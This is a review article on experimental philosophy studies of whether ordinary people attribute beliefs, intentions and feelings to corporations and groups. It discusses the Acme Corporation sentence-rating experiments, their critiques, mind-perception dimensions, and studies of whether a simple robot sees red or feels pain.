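# Folk attributions of feelings and beliefs to corporations and groups

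## What it means to say that a company thinks or feels

English speakers describe organisations with much the same words they use for people. They say that a company wants to enter a market, a government believes its neighbour is hiding weapons, or a football club hates its rival. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) quotes news reports in which Apple "thinks carefully" about its products, "wants" owners to sell back their old iPhones and "intends" to work with record labels. Few readers find such sentences strange, but "The company is in pain" sounds odd, or like a figure of speech for falling sales.

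Researchers who study folk attributions to groups ask which statements about a group's thoughts or feelings people accept, and what people mean by them. "Folk" here means people without special training in philosophy or psychology. Much of this work belongs to experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to test philosophers' claims about what people ordinarily think. The field's best-known finding about groups, from studies of corporations by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, is that people seem more willing to attribute thoughts to groups than to attribute feelings to them. We will call this pattern the asymmetry.

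### Intentional and phenomenal states

An intentional state is a mental state directed at something, such as a belief that prices will rise, a desire for a merger, or a plan to close a factory. In everyday English, "intentional" has the narrower meaning "on purpose". An intention is only one kind of intentional state. The belief that today is Tuesday is also an intentional state, although nobody holds it on purpose. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, describes the everyday notion of intentional action, drawing on studies he ran with Knobe. For people to count an act as intentional, the agent must want some outcome, believe that the act will lead to it, form an intention to act, and be aware of carrying the intention out. For difficult acts, people also look for skill, so they don't count a lucky shot as intentional.

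A phenomenal state is a mental state that feels a certain way to whoever is in it, such as pain or felt joy. This definition leaves aside what the state is about and what behaviour it causes. Philosophers can therefore imagine the whole population of China imitating the workings of one brain and still ask whether the resulting system would feel anything.

A state can be of both kinds, and emotions seem to be. Regret is about something, such as a failed merger, and it also hurts. Experts disagree over which part is essential. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the field, Reuter contrasts theorists who identify anger with the feeling of anger with "cognitivists", such as Martha Nussbaum, who instead treat emotions as a kind of judgment. If the cognitivists are right, a company that can make judgments might regret a merger without feeling anything. Someone who accepts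 "the company regrets the merger" may have only the judgment in mind, in which case we can't tell from their answer whether they think companies feel.

Pain is a less safe test than it looks, because many lay people seem to distinguish having a pain from feeling one, while most philosophers and pain scientists hold that they are the same. Reuter and Justin Sytsma described soldiers who show no sign of pain from a serious wound until the battle is over. Asked about an injured soldier during the fighting, 70.2% of participants chose "has pain but does not feel it" over "has no pain". In a related study, 65% thought that a woman could merely hallucinate a pain in her ankle. Reuter and Sytsma concluded that most people probably think of pain as something located in a part of the body. Others have objected that the answers shift with context and that the word "pain" may have several senses. On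 either account, a person who denies that a company is in pain could be thinking only that it has no body in which a pain could be located.

Researchers also cannot avoid these words by asking about consciousness directly. The word "consciousness" occurs 21,011 times in a large corpus of contemporary American English, but by Reuter's count roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and in the others it often just means being awake. Researchers can instead ask about several familiar states, such as anger, pain and belief, and see whether the answers fall into the groups that philosophers would predict.

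### The group and its members

The word "company" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a group agent (an organised group that people treat as acting in its own right) or to a collection of people who happen to share an employer or an investment. Jenkins and colleagues point out that "Acme Corp. is in debt" can be true while every employee and stockholder is rich, and that "The employees and stockholders of Acme Corp. are all in debt" can be true while the firm has plenty of cash.

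A company's debts are easy to tell apart from its employees' debts because companies keep separate accounts, but no similar record separates a company's beliefs from those of the people in it. An example from the same paper, "United Food Corp. believes that the new policy is morally unacceptable," can be read in three ways. On a literal reading, the speaker ascribes the belief to the company itself. On a summative reading, the speaker means that all or most of its members hold the belief. On a metonymic reading, the company's name stands for particular people connected with it, such as its executives, just as a remark about whether a country is hiding nuclear weapons may really be about the country's leader. Jenkins and colleagues grant that talk of what a company believes could be "just a linguistic shortcut" of this sort. The asymmetry is relevant to how people think of group minds only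 to the extent that some people take these sentences literally.

### What a rating measures

In a typical experiment, the participant reads a short story, then a sentence or question about it, and marks a number from 1 to 7. The scale may run from "No" to "Yes", or it may measure how true or how natural the sentence is. Researchers average the answers and compare each average with the neutral midpoint, 4, and with the averages for other sentences.

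For their first experiment, Jenkins and colleagues recruited 116 students and faculty outside a dining hall at Yale and gave each of them eight stories. One described a large organisation that builds a space shuttle. Some members write the software, others build the exterior, others look after the fuel, and nobody works on all of it. A randomly chosen part of the sample answered questions about the group, such as whether the organisation knows how to build a space shuttle. The rest answered questions about the members, either whether any of them knows how or whether each of them does. Across the four stories of this kind, the average answer about the group was above the midpoint of the scale and above both averages for the members. Each participant answered only one form of question, so the difference cannot come from participants contrasting the group with its members as they answered.

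A difference like that is better evidence than any single average, because a general tendency to rate high or low affects both sides of the comparison. An average of 4 might come from participants who are all undecided or from an even split between firm yes and firm no. Low naturalness ratings are even harder to interpret, since a true sentence can sound odd simply because nobody talks that way. Researchers try to control for this with a minimal pair, two test sentences that differ only in the feature being studied and match in length, grammar and general strangeness, but it is not always clear that they have succeeded.

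High ratings have a different weakness. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can think of a clock or a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require something like a brain. People might agree with a sentence about a company in the same way. A rating measures how willing they are to agree with the wording, and researchers need further experiments with other questions to find out how far they believe it.

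### How people sort mental capacities

The asymmetry presupposes a distinction between thinking and feeling. Whether ordinary people draw that distinction is a separate empirical question, and the standard answer comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Visitors to their website compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, an infant, several adults (one of them dead, another in a persistent vegetative state), God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey applied one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, to all 78 possible pairs. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, covering eighteen mental capacities and six personal judgments about the characters.

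They then averaged the scores and ran a principal components analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. If the characters that rank high on fear also rank high on hunger, one dimension can represent both. The analysis produced two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, pride and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. Agency, the capacity to think and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

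The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected agency with being a moral agent, which can do wrong, and experience with being a moral patient, which can be wronged. If the scheme extends to corporations, people would blame but not pity a company that they see as having agency but no experience. This is a conjecture, because none of the thirteen characters was a company or any other group.

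The division between experience and agency is also less clean than the labels suggest. The supplement to Gray and colleagues lists each capacity's "loading", roughly its correlation with each dimension. Hunger falls clearly under experience, with loadings of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency. Pride, an emotion that a press release might ascribe to a firm, loads almost equally on both, at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Consciousness has the same loadings. Thought is officially part of agency, but it loads at 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience.

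Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, raised a more basic objection. Each survey on the original website dealt with one capacity, so nobody filling it in had to consider whether joy and pain belong together. The method therefore shows how people rank beings, but not how they divide up the mind. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate a single character on forty capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). They began with a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what these can do, and the pattern of disagreement shows which other capacities people who attribute one capacity to a robot also attribute to it. In a later study, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

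All four studies by Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities. "Body" included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. "Heart" included embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong and self-restraint. "Mind" included remembering, seeing, detecting sounds and working toward a goal. When the researchers used the older method of comparing characters, they found the same two dimensions as earlier research, even with their own longer list of capacities, so the difference in method explains the difference in results.

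Two of these findings complicate tests of attributions to companies. The item "having intentions" loaded about equally on body, heart and mind. "Holding beliefs" grouped with heart items such as guilt and pride, probably because many participants took "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions. Participants told that a company "believes" a policy is unacceptable may therefore think the company has such a conviction, when the philosopher meant only that it takes something to be true.

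Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also arrived at three dimensions, and he did include groups. In his first study 160 undergraduates each rated one of sixteen agents, a city council and a large company among them, on 28 statements such as "can feel joy", from "definitely not true" (0) to "definitely true" (7). He named the dimensions affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. The analysis pooled all the agents, and with 148 usable questionnaires only about nine people can have rated each one, so the study is evidence about how capacities cluster and hardly any about companies in particular. The clusters differ from Weisman's in places that matter here:

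| Study | Pain | Social and moral emotions | Thought and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Experience | Pride and embarrassment: experience, with agency close behind | Thought: agency, with experience close behind |
| Weisman and colleagues | Body | Pride, guilt and embarrassment: heart | Holding beliefs: heart; remembering: mind |
| Malle, first study | Affect | Shame: moral and mental regulation | Believing and deliberating: moral and mental regulation; knowing and remembering: reality interaction |

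Pain falls in the same group as hunger from study to study, but the grouping of social and moral emotions varies, even within Malle's series. Shame was first grouped with values and deliberation, while compassion and gratitude fell under affect, alongside pain, in the second study.

The number of dimensions therefore matters for any claim that people deny "feelings" to companies. A researcher can test a few emotions and draw a conclusion about the rest of experience if experience is one category, but not if it is two or three. Regret resembles guilt, and in the first of Weisman and colleagues' studies, guilt loaded at 0.79 on heart and 0.27 on body, while pain loaded at 0.09 on heart and 0.92 on body. Someone could consistently attribute regret to a company but not pain. Participants also credited robots quite strongly with seeing things and sensing temperatures. Most philosophers consider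 seeing a phenomenal state, so participants evidently deny machines something narrower than phenomenal states in general.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, found that people's ratings best fitted a single scale from no mind to full mind, rather than two dimensions. Every participant rated all of the forty or more entities, which included Google, a university, a court of law, the International Red Cross and the United Nations. All five ranked below a cockroach, and Google ranked just below a tree. But the four studies used only eleven capacities in total, and the one that produced this ranking used only six, three of which were hunger, fear and pleasure. An organisation rated high on memory but at the bottom on hunger would end up low on a combined scale, so the ranking doesn't show whether people see companies as mindless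 or as able to think but not feel.

Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, tried to reconcile the two main structures by separating two sources of variation in ratings: differences between the beings judged and differences between the people judging them. In two online samples, of 157 and 150 people, differences between beings yielded agency and experience, while differences between judges yielded something close to body, heart and mind. If that holds for organisations, the two-dimensional scheme is the right one for comparing a company with a dog or a person, and the three-dimensional one is right for asking whether somebody who grants a company pride will also grant it pain.

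## The finding that people grant companies intentions but not feelings

Surveys of mind perception included a company as at most one entry in a long list, but Knobe and Prinz made companies central to the experiments they published in 2008. Sytsma traces the beginnings of the field to that paper in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. Knobe and Prinz were mainly interested in consciousness. Philosophers often assume that untrained people already have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, even if they have no everyday word for it. Sytsma and Machery (2009) explain why this assumption matters in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. David Chalmers, for example, has called phenomenal consciousness "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives", which is hard to believe if nobody but philosophers has noticed it.

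Companies looked like a good test case because they act like people in some ways but have a very different physical makeup. A company makes and carries out plans, but it has departments and committees instead of a head and limbs. If people judge only by what a thing does, they should be about as willing to say that a company feels as that it plans. If they also consider its makeup, but only when judging whether it has feelings, they should say that a company plans but deny that it feels.

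### The phrase search

Knobe and Prinz first searched existing text for phrases that attribute mental states to Microsoft and other real companies, and compared how often different kinds of phrase occurred. According to Reuter, phrases such as "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft decides" were frequent, but phrases like "Microsoft feels happy" did not occur.

This evidence has the advantage that the writers weren't answering a researcher's question, but it is much less clear why they avoided phrases that attribute feelings to companies. They may have thought that companies cannot feel, or they may have had no occasion to mention it, since a company's intentions can move its share price and its happiness is rarely news. The counts would be easier to interpret alongside counts of the same phrases used about people. Writers probably report what a chief executive intends far more often than they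 report that she feels happy. A search for "feels happy" also misses "is delighted", the wording a press office would use.

### Ten sentences about Acme Corporation

For their next study, Knobe and Prinz wrote ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, and asked participants to rate each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed states that philosophers usually regard as phenomenal, and five ascribed non-phenomenal states such as beliefs and intentions. The sentence saying that Acme "intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.3, while the one saying that it "is now experiencing great joy" averaged 3.7. Average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the non-phenomenal sentences, with a mean of about 6.2, and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the phenomenal ones, with a mean of about 3.1.

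Sytsma and Machery reject much of what Knobe and Prinz concluded from these ratings, but they obtained the same pattern themselves. They gave the ten sentences to 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh, on a scale from 1 ("clearly weird") to 7 ("clearly natural"):

| Acme Corporation ... | Kind of state | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product | Non-phenomenal | 6.5 | 0.8 |
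| has just decided on a new marketing plan | Non-phenomenal | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| wants to change its image | Non-phenomenal | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| believes its profit margin will increase | Non-phenomenal | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| knows it can never compete with a rival | Non-phenomenal | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | Phenomenal | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| is experiencing great joy | Phenomenal | 2.9 | 1.7 |
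| is getting depressed | Phenomenal | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | Phenomenal | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| is vividly imagining a purple square | Phenomenal | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Participants largely agreed that the sentence about pain sounded weird, but they disagreed about the one about the urge. The standard deviation for the urge was 1.9, close to the 2.0 that would result if equal numbers of participants had chosen each of the seven points on the scale.

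The high rating for the sentence about Acme's urge had already surprised Knobe and Prinz. It was probably their study's highest average for a phenomenal state, 4.7, which is on the natural side of the midpoint. They ran a quick follow-up in which some participants read that Acme "is experiencing" the urge and others that it "is feeling" the urge. The averages were 2.9 with "experiencing" and 3.9 with "feeling", or 3.5 overall, and Knobe and Prinz suggested that the first rating had been high by chance. Knobe's later Scientific American article, *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, lists the urge among the sentences that participants had rejected.

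Sytsma and Machery's participants also rated the urge to pursue internet advertising more than a point higher than any other phenomenal state, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. This urge is close to a desire to advertise, and business reporters often attribute such desires to companies. Participants may have attended to the advertising and paid little attention to the word "experiencing". If so, a sentence can contain a word that philosophers associate with consciousness without making readers think about consciousness.

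### Regret with and without "feeling"

Knobe and Prinz next asked why people object to saying that a company is "feeling upset." One possible explanation is that people take the phrase to mean simply being upset, and think that no company can be upset. Knobe and Prinz preferred the explanation that the phrase requires the company to be both upset and phenomenally conscious. If this is right, people should be willing to say that a company is upset, but not that it feels upset.

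The ratings matched Knobe and Prinz's prediction. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. Similarly, "is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, and "is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe regret to a group agent, and that "the problem is simply that it cannot feel upset or feel regret."

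This comparison is more informative than the ten-sentence list because the company and the emotion stay the same. Participants accepted "regrets", so their rejection of "feeling regret" can't have been because they think companies can't have any emotions. However, the sentences differ in more than the word "feeling", since only the versions without it mention what Acme regrets or is upset about.

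The earlier sentence "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" also fits the preferred explanation badly. It contains neither "feeling" nor "experiencing", so one might expect people to treat it like "is upset", but in Sytsma and Machery's study it averaged 1.9, below "experiencing great joy". Knobe and Prinz could plausibly reply that depression is a feeling whether or not anybody uses the word. But then researchers cannot rely on the word "feeling" to identify sentences that ascribe phenomenal states, and have to decide for each emotion whether the feeling is essential.

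### From the ratings to a folk concept

The argument from these results to a folk concept of consciousness can be set out in five steps:

1. People rate sentences about a company according to the kind of state: non-phenomenal states sound natural and phenomenal states sound weird.
2. Participants take the sentences to be about the company itself.
3. The word "feeling" tells participants that the state is phenomenal.
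4. The low ratings do not come from something else that people associate with these states, such as the behaviour that usually goes with them.
5. Therefore, people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and they are unwilling to apply it to groups.

Critics of premise 1 accept the ratings but doubt that they result from whether the state is phenomenal or non-phenomenal. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, argues that an experiment on phenomenal states in groups needs two comparisons, one with non-phenomenal states and one with individuals. All ten sentences in the original list were about Acme. "Acme is now vividly imagining a purple square" may sound weird partly because it is abrupt, as is "Sasha is now vividly imagining a purple square." Without ratings for Sasha, we can't tell how much of the low score is due to the subject being a company.

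Disputes about summative and metonymic readings concern premise 2. If "Acme intends" means only that Acme's executives intend, the ratings are evidence about how people talk rather than about group minds.

Premise 3 depends on how people ordinarily use "feeling" and "experiencing". Arico follows other researchers in treating these words as signs of a phenomenal state, but he gives reasons to doubt this practice. One of his own test sentences describes the F.B.I. as "feeling pressure to apprehend terrorist operatives", and a reader could easily agree with it while thinking only of demands from politicians. "Experience" is also an unreliable sign. Sytsma and Fischer found in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical* that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events, as when a shipping company has twenty years' experience.

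Some evidence also supports premise 3. Reuter describes a study of written language, conducted with Rodrigo Díaz, in which people distinguished being angry, happy or sad from feeling that way. "Feeling" therefore seems to add something to an emotion word, though not necessarily everything philosophers mean by phenomenal consciousness.

Knobe and Prinz defended premise 4 with an imaginary case. Suppose Microsoft has a department that monitors its cash flow and warns the other departments when it drops too low. Those departments then stop work on their projects and reflect on the mistakes they may have been making. Knobe and Prinz argued that this state has much the same causes and effects as depression, or at least resembles depression as closely as a company's intentions resemble a person's. If people still won't call the company depressed, the reason must be something other than the state's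 causes and effects. Knobe and Prinz thought it was the company's physical constitution, and they explored this further with stories about an enchanted chair.

Sytsma and Machery agree that a company could work this way, but they see no reason to think participants imagined Acme doing so. A participant reading a single sentence about Acme might think of things joyful people do, such as laughing and smiling, and notice that a company can't do them. That participant could reject the sentence without having any concept of phenomenal consciousness. This is a serious gap in Knobe and Prinz's argument, because it depends on how participants pictured Acme and they described only how a company might be organised.

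The five phenomenal sentences also don't fully support the conclusion in step 5, because none of them concerns perception. People may attribute some phenomenal states to a thing and deny it others, as with the robots in Weisman and colleagues' surveys. Sytsma and Machery tested this with a simple robot that either sorted colours or avoided something painful. Reuter reports that lay participants agreed that the robot saw red (an average of 5.15 on a seven-point scale) but denied that it felt pain (2.54). Participants with a background in philosophy mostly denied that it saw red. People who deny that a company feels joy or pain may likewise be using a narrower category than the philosophers' category of phenomenal states.

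### Weird sentences and false ones

Even if all four premises held, the scale would measure how natural the sentences sound, and a false sentence can sound natural. Acme doesn't exist, so participants couldn't judge whether it intended to release a product in January. The sentence would sound just as natural about a company that had cancelled all its products.

Low ratings come somewhat closer to showing what people think is false. Sytsma and Machery gave another group of 22 people sentences about things that only an individual can do, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. Presumably it sounded weird because a company can't eat. The highest average among the five such sentences was 2.0, for Acme having insomnia. The sentences about depression, pain and the purple square fall within the same range, so participants may have thought those states were impossible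 for a company too. Joy (2.9) and the urge (4.0) scored higher, so many people evidently found those sentences odd but less absurd than a company eating a burrito.

Asking people directly gives better evidence that they deny feelings to companies. In their study of the enchanted chair, Knobe and Prinz also asked whether Acme can feel happy or sad, and the average answer was 1.8 out of 7. In Scientific American, Knobe mentions further support from Gray and colleagues, who later compared Google with God and found that people saw both as having agency but little experience. Researchers also found the effect in Hong Kong when they repeated the work on groups there.

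Given these results, many people would probably deny that a company feels happy if someone asked them outright. But the results don't show what these people would mean by that. They might think that a company has no inner life, or only that it has no body with which to laugh or cry. Either view could lead someone to give the same low rating, but Knobe and Prinz's argument for a folk concept of consciousness works only if people hold the first view.

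## Whether the wording of the test sentences produced the difference

When Knobe and Prinz changed "regrets its recent decision" to "is feeling regret", they added the word "feeling" and removed the mention of a decision. Either change could have lowered the ratings.

A minimal pair would differ only in the word "feeling". "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling" would be paired with "Acme is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling", and "Acme is upset" with "Acme is feeling upset". In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico calls the added phrase "about the court's recent ruling" the context. He and other critics ran new experiments to find out whether the missing context or the word "feeling" had caused the low ratings.

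### Moving the context to the other sentence

Sytsma and Machery reversed the arrangement, adding context to the sentences with "feeling" and leaving it out of the others. Some of their 51 participants rated "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling", and others rated "Acme Corporation is upset". If "feeling" had caused the low ratings, the sentence containing it should still have scored lower, but it averaged 3.9 against 3.0. "Feeling regret about its recent decision" also averaged 3.9, against 3.2 for "Acme Corporation regrets". Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059 and p = 0.15), but Knobe and Prinz's large gap had disappeared.

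This doesn't yet show that "feeling" makes no difference, because Sytsma and Machery's sentences also differ in two ways at once. Between them, though, the two studies cover all four versions of the sentence:

| Acme ... | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| is upset | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| is feeling upset | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |

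Adding the context raises the average by 2.3 points without "feeling" and by 2.0 points with it. Adding "feeling" lowers the average by 1.1 points without the context and by 1.4 points with it. These comparisons are between different groups of people, one of which may have been harsher. A harsher group would make one of the two drops for "feeling" too large and the other too small by the same amount, so the average drop, about 1.2 points, would stay the same. The regret sentences give similar averages, 1.3 points for "feeling" and 2.0 for the context, although "Acme Corporation regrets" is hardly a complete sentence. By this rough estimate, the context matters more, but "feeling" may matter too.

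Sytsma and Machery then tested a true minimal pair. They turned Knobe and Prinz's example of a company short of cash into a story about a stockbroker, John, who tells investors that depression is a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation. He says Acme is in that state because its departments have stopped work to reflect on their mistakes. John advises investors to wait before buying shares because "Acme Corporation is depressed" in one version and because "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" in the other. The 48 participants gave the two statements almost identical average ratings, 4.1 and 4.0.

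The study had so few participants, and their answers varied so much, that it could have missed a real drop of up to about one point, though not a drop of more than three points like the ones Knobe and Prinz reported. Another weakness is that the story defines depression without mentioning how it feels, so participants could have applied the same definition to "feeling depressed". Sytsma and Machery themselves suspected that people took John to be redefining the word and varied in how willing they were to accept his definition. That would also explain why both averages fell at the midpoint of the scale.

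### McDonald's and Donald

Arico designed a fuller test. He varied whether a sentence was about a group or an individual, whether it contained a word such as "feeling", and whether it supplied a context. That makes eight versions of each sentence, as in this example:

| | Group | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | McDonald's is upset. | Donald is upset. |
| "Feeling" | McDonald's is feeling upset. | Donald is feeling upset. |
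| Context | McDonald's is upset about the court's recent ruling. | Donald is upset about the court's recent ruling. |
| "Feeling" and context | McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling. | Donald is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling. |

He wrote twelve such sets. In others, the Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl, Jamba Juice was experiencing great joy after a promotion, and Cisco Systems was feeling exhausted after a rough day on the Stock Exchange.

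As Reuter reports in his review, the word "feeling" had no effect on how natural the sentences sounded. Three of the tests in Arico's notes appear, from their degrees of freedom, to concern this comparison, and their p-values are 0.53, 0.20 and 0.53. The context, by contrast, made a clear difference to the sentences about groups and none to the sentences about individuals:

| Effect of adding a context | Groups | Individuals |
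|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "feeling" or similar | t(28) = 3.39, p = 0.002 | t(31) = 0.20, p = 0.84 |
| Sentences without | t(28) = 4.37, p < 0.001 | t(31) = −0.04, p = 0.97 |
| All sentences | t(28) = 4.92, p < 0.00005 | t(31) = −0.14, p = 0.89 |

The t statistic is the average difference divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a value near zero means the context had no measurable effect. Judging by the numbers in brackets, 29 people rated groups and 32 rated individuals. A combined analysis of the two samples, crossing context with type of subject, was also highly significant (F(1, 59) = 21.49, p = 0.00002).

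Part of the contrast between groups and individuals may come from the rating scale. "Donald is upset" already sounds natural, so adding a reason can hardly raise its rating. With "McDonald's is upset," readers wonder what could upset a restaurant chain until the sentence mentions the court's ruling. According to Reuter, participants found it much stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset, but mainly when the sentences gave no context.

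Some of Arico's sentence pairs differ in more than whether they include the word "feeling". The Art History Department is "vividly imagining" a purple square in one version and "strongly considering" it in the other, and the F.B.I. is either "feeling pressure" or "under pressure". With only 29 people rating the groups, the experiment would also probably have missed a small effect of "feeling". Still, both his results and the stockbroker story indicate that the word has a much smaller effect than Knobe and Prinz supposed.

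### What participants were agreeing to

If "feeling upset about the ruling" sounds as natural as "upset about the ruling", people may be willing to attribute feelings to McDonald's. Arico leans towards this kind of explanation. He thinks a suitable context can lead people to treat a group as an agent, and they then attribute mental states to it without distinguishing those that are felt from those that aren't.

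Arico also discusses the possibility that people use "feeling proud" more loosely of a team that has just won the Super Bowl than they would elsewhere, in a sense that can apply to groups. Someone who says that the Giants felt proud would then not be attributing a conscious feeling to the team. Arico accepts that his data fit both explanations and says that new evidence could change his mind.

The deflationary explanation deserves more weight than he gives it. English speakers often use "feel" where nobody has sensations in mind, as when a board "feels that the offer is too low". A reader told that McDonald's "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" may take this to mean that the company objects to the ruling and might appeal. On that reading, the version without "feeling" means the same thing, so we should expect even people who think that companies have no feelings to rate the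 two versions equally.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to Arico the opposite possibility, that the sentences without "feeling" already attribute a felt state. This is most plausible for "The battalion is in excruciating pain", which Arico counted as non-phenomenal because it contains neither "feeling" nor "experiencing". Few people would think that excruciating pain is a phenomenal state only when the sentence includes the word "feeling". If both versions attribute a felt state, equal ratings show only that people treat two ways of attributing it alike.

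The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants rated how the sentences sounded, not what they meant. But it undermines the argument from "feeling regret" to a folk concept of consciousness, because that argument depends on the word "feeling" affecting the ratings on its own.

It does less to undermine the wider asymmetry. None of Arico's sentences ascribes a belief or an intention to a group, so he didn't test the contrast between "Acme intends to release a new product" and "Acme is feeling excruciating pain". Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, overstates the result in writing that the difference between phenomenal and non-phenomenal states disappeared once researchers corrected the design. The difference between sentences with and without "feeling" disappeared, but Sytsma and Machery themselves reproduced the gap in the original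 list of ten sentences.

Context could nevertheless explain part of that gap. All five non-phenomenal sentences about Acme say what the state is about, such as a new product or a marketing plan, whereas the sentences about joy, depression and pain give no reason for those feelings. A business context would also help explain the fairly high rating for the urge "to pursue internet advertising". But "vividly imagining a purple square" also says what the state is about, and Sytsma and Machery's participants found it as weird as excruciating pain. Context probably helps only if it involves something companies deal with, and it is hard to think of a context that would make a company's excruciating pain sound as natural as its plans.

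### A robot that saw red

Even if "feeling" is a poor marker, people might have a concept of phenomenal consciousness that other questions could reveal. Sytsma and Machery thought that companies were unsuitable for testing this. A company differs from a person in many ways, and almost any of these differences could explain why people deny that a company feels joy. A lifelike android such as Data in *Star Trek* would cause the opposite problem, because people might attribute every mental state to him. They proposed asking instead about a simple robot that could carry out a task as a person would but looked nothing like one.

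In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) gave participants stories about a robot, Jimmy, who had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In one version he succeeded, and participants were asked, "Did Jimmy see red?" In another, the red box gave him an electric shock, he didn't try to move it again, and participants were asked whether he felt pain. Other participants read the same stories about a human being. All participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

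Philosophers standardly use seeing red and feeling pain as examples of phenomenal states. Someone who shares this classification and thinks a simple robot has no experiences should therefore deny that Jimmy has either. Lay participants denied only that he felt pain, whereas those with a background in philosophy gave seeing red an average rating of 3.48, according to Reuter. Sytsma and Machery concluded that the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness is not the ordinary one. But 3.48 is only about half a point below "not sure", so many of the philosophers can't have been confident that Jimmy saw nothing.

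The lay result has held up well. Critics suggested that people had answered without thinking, so Sytsma and Machery repeated the study with blue as the target colour and added a short test of how readily people override a first impression. Sytsma reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that scores on that test didn't correlate with the answers about Jimmy, the robot. Even when the researchers printed the story so badly that people had to read it slowly, most participants still said that he saw blue. Wyrwa adds that the XPhi Replicability Project, an attempt to repeat forty studies in experimental philosophy, again found lay people more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

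The explanation has been less stable. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that lay people group mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. Pain has valence, but seeing a red box usually doesn't. An experiment with smells seemed to support this proposal, since people were more willing to say that the robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled vomit or bananas. Sytsma gave the idea up after further experiments. He now favours what he calls the naive view, that people think colours are in objects just as they think pains are in injured body parts. On this view, people think a robot with a camera can detect the colour of a box but can't feel pain, because it has no flesh for the pain to be in.

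### Two senses of "see"

Sytsma and Machery's conclusion depends on how participants understood "see red". The phrase can mean having a visual experience of red (the phenomenal sense) or only using light to pick out red things, as a supermarket scanner might (the informational sense). Several philosophers, including David Chalmers, have objected that lay participants may have attributed seeing red to Jimmy only in the informational sense. Someone could do that and still share the philosophers' concept of experience. This is known as the ambiguity objection.

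Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people had said "Jimmy saw red" because they had no better way to report that he had processed the colour. So they let participants tick any statements that seemed right from a list that included "Jimmy detected green", "Jimmy saw green" and "Jimmy identified the green box". Of those who read about Jimmy, 28% ticked "saw", compared with 57% of those who read about a human, Timmy.

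In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma replies that the list must have been flawed, because only half of the participants ticked "Timmy detected green", although Timmy was a normal student who had just found the green box. The list always put "detected" before "saw", and people who took the words as synonyms may have ticked only one. When Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people and a blue box, 42% agreed that Jimmy saw blue. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements on the list, just over half agreed.

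So Fiala and colleagues' figure of 28% was probably too low. But 67.5% of Sytsma's participants said that Timmy saw blue, which leaves a gap of about 25 percentage points between the human and the robot, not much smaller than the 29-point gap in the original experiment. Since both had found the right box, some people evidently think that seeing requires more than succeeding at the task, and the extra requirement might be visual experience.

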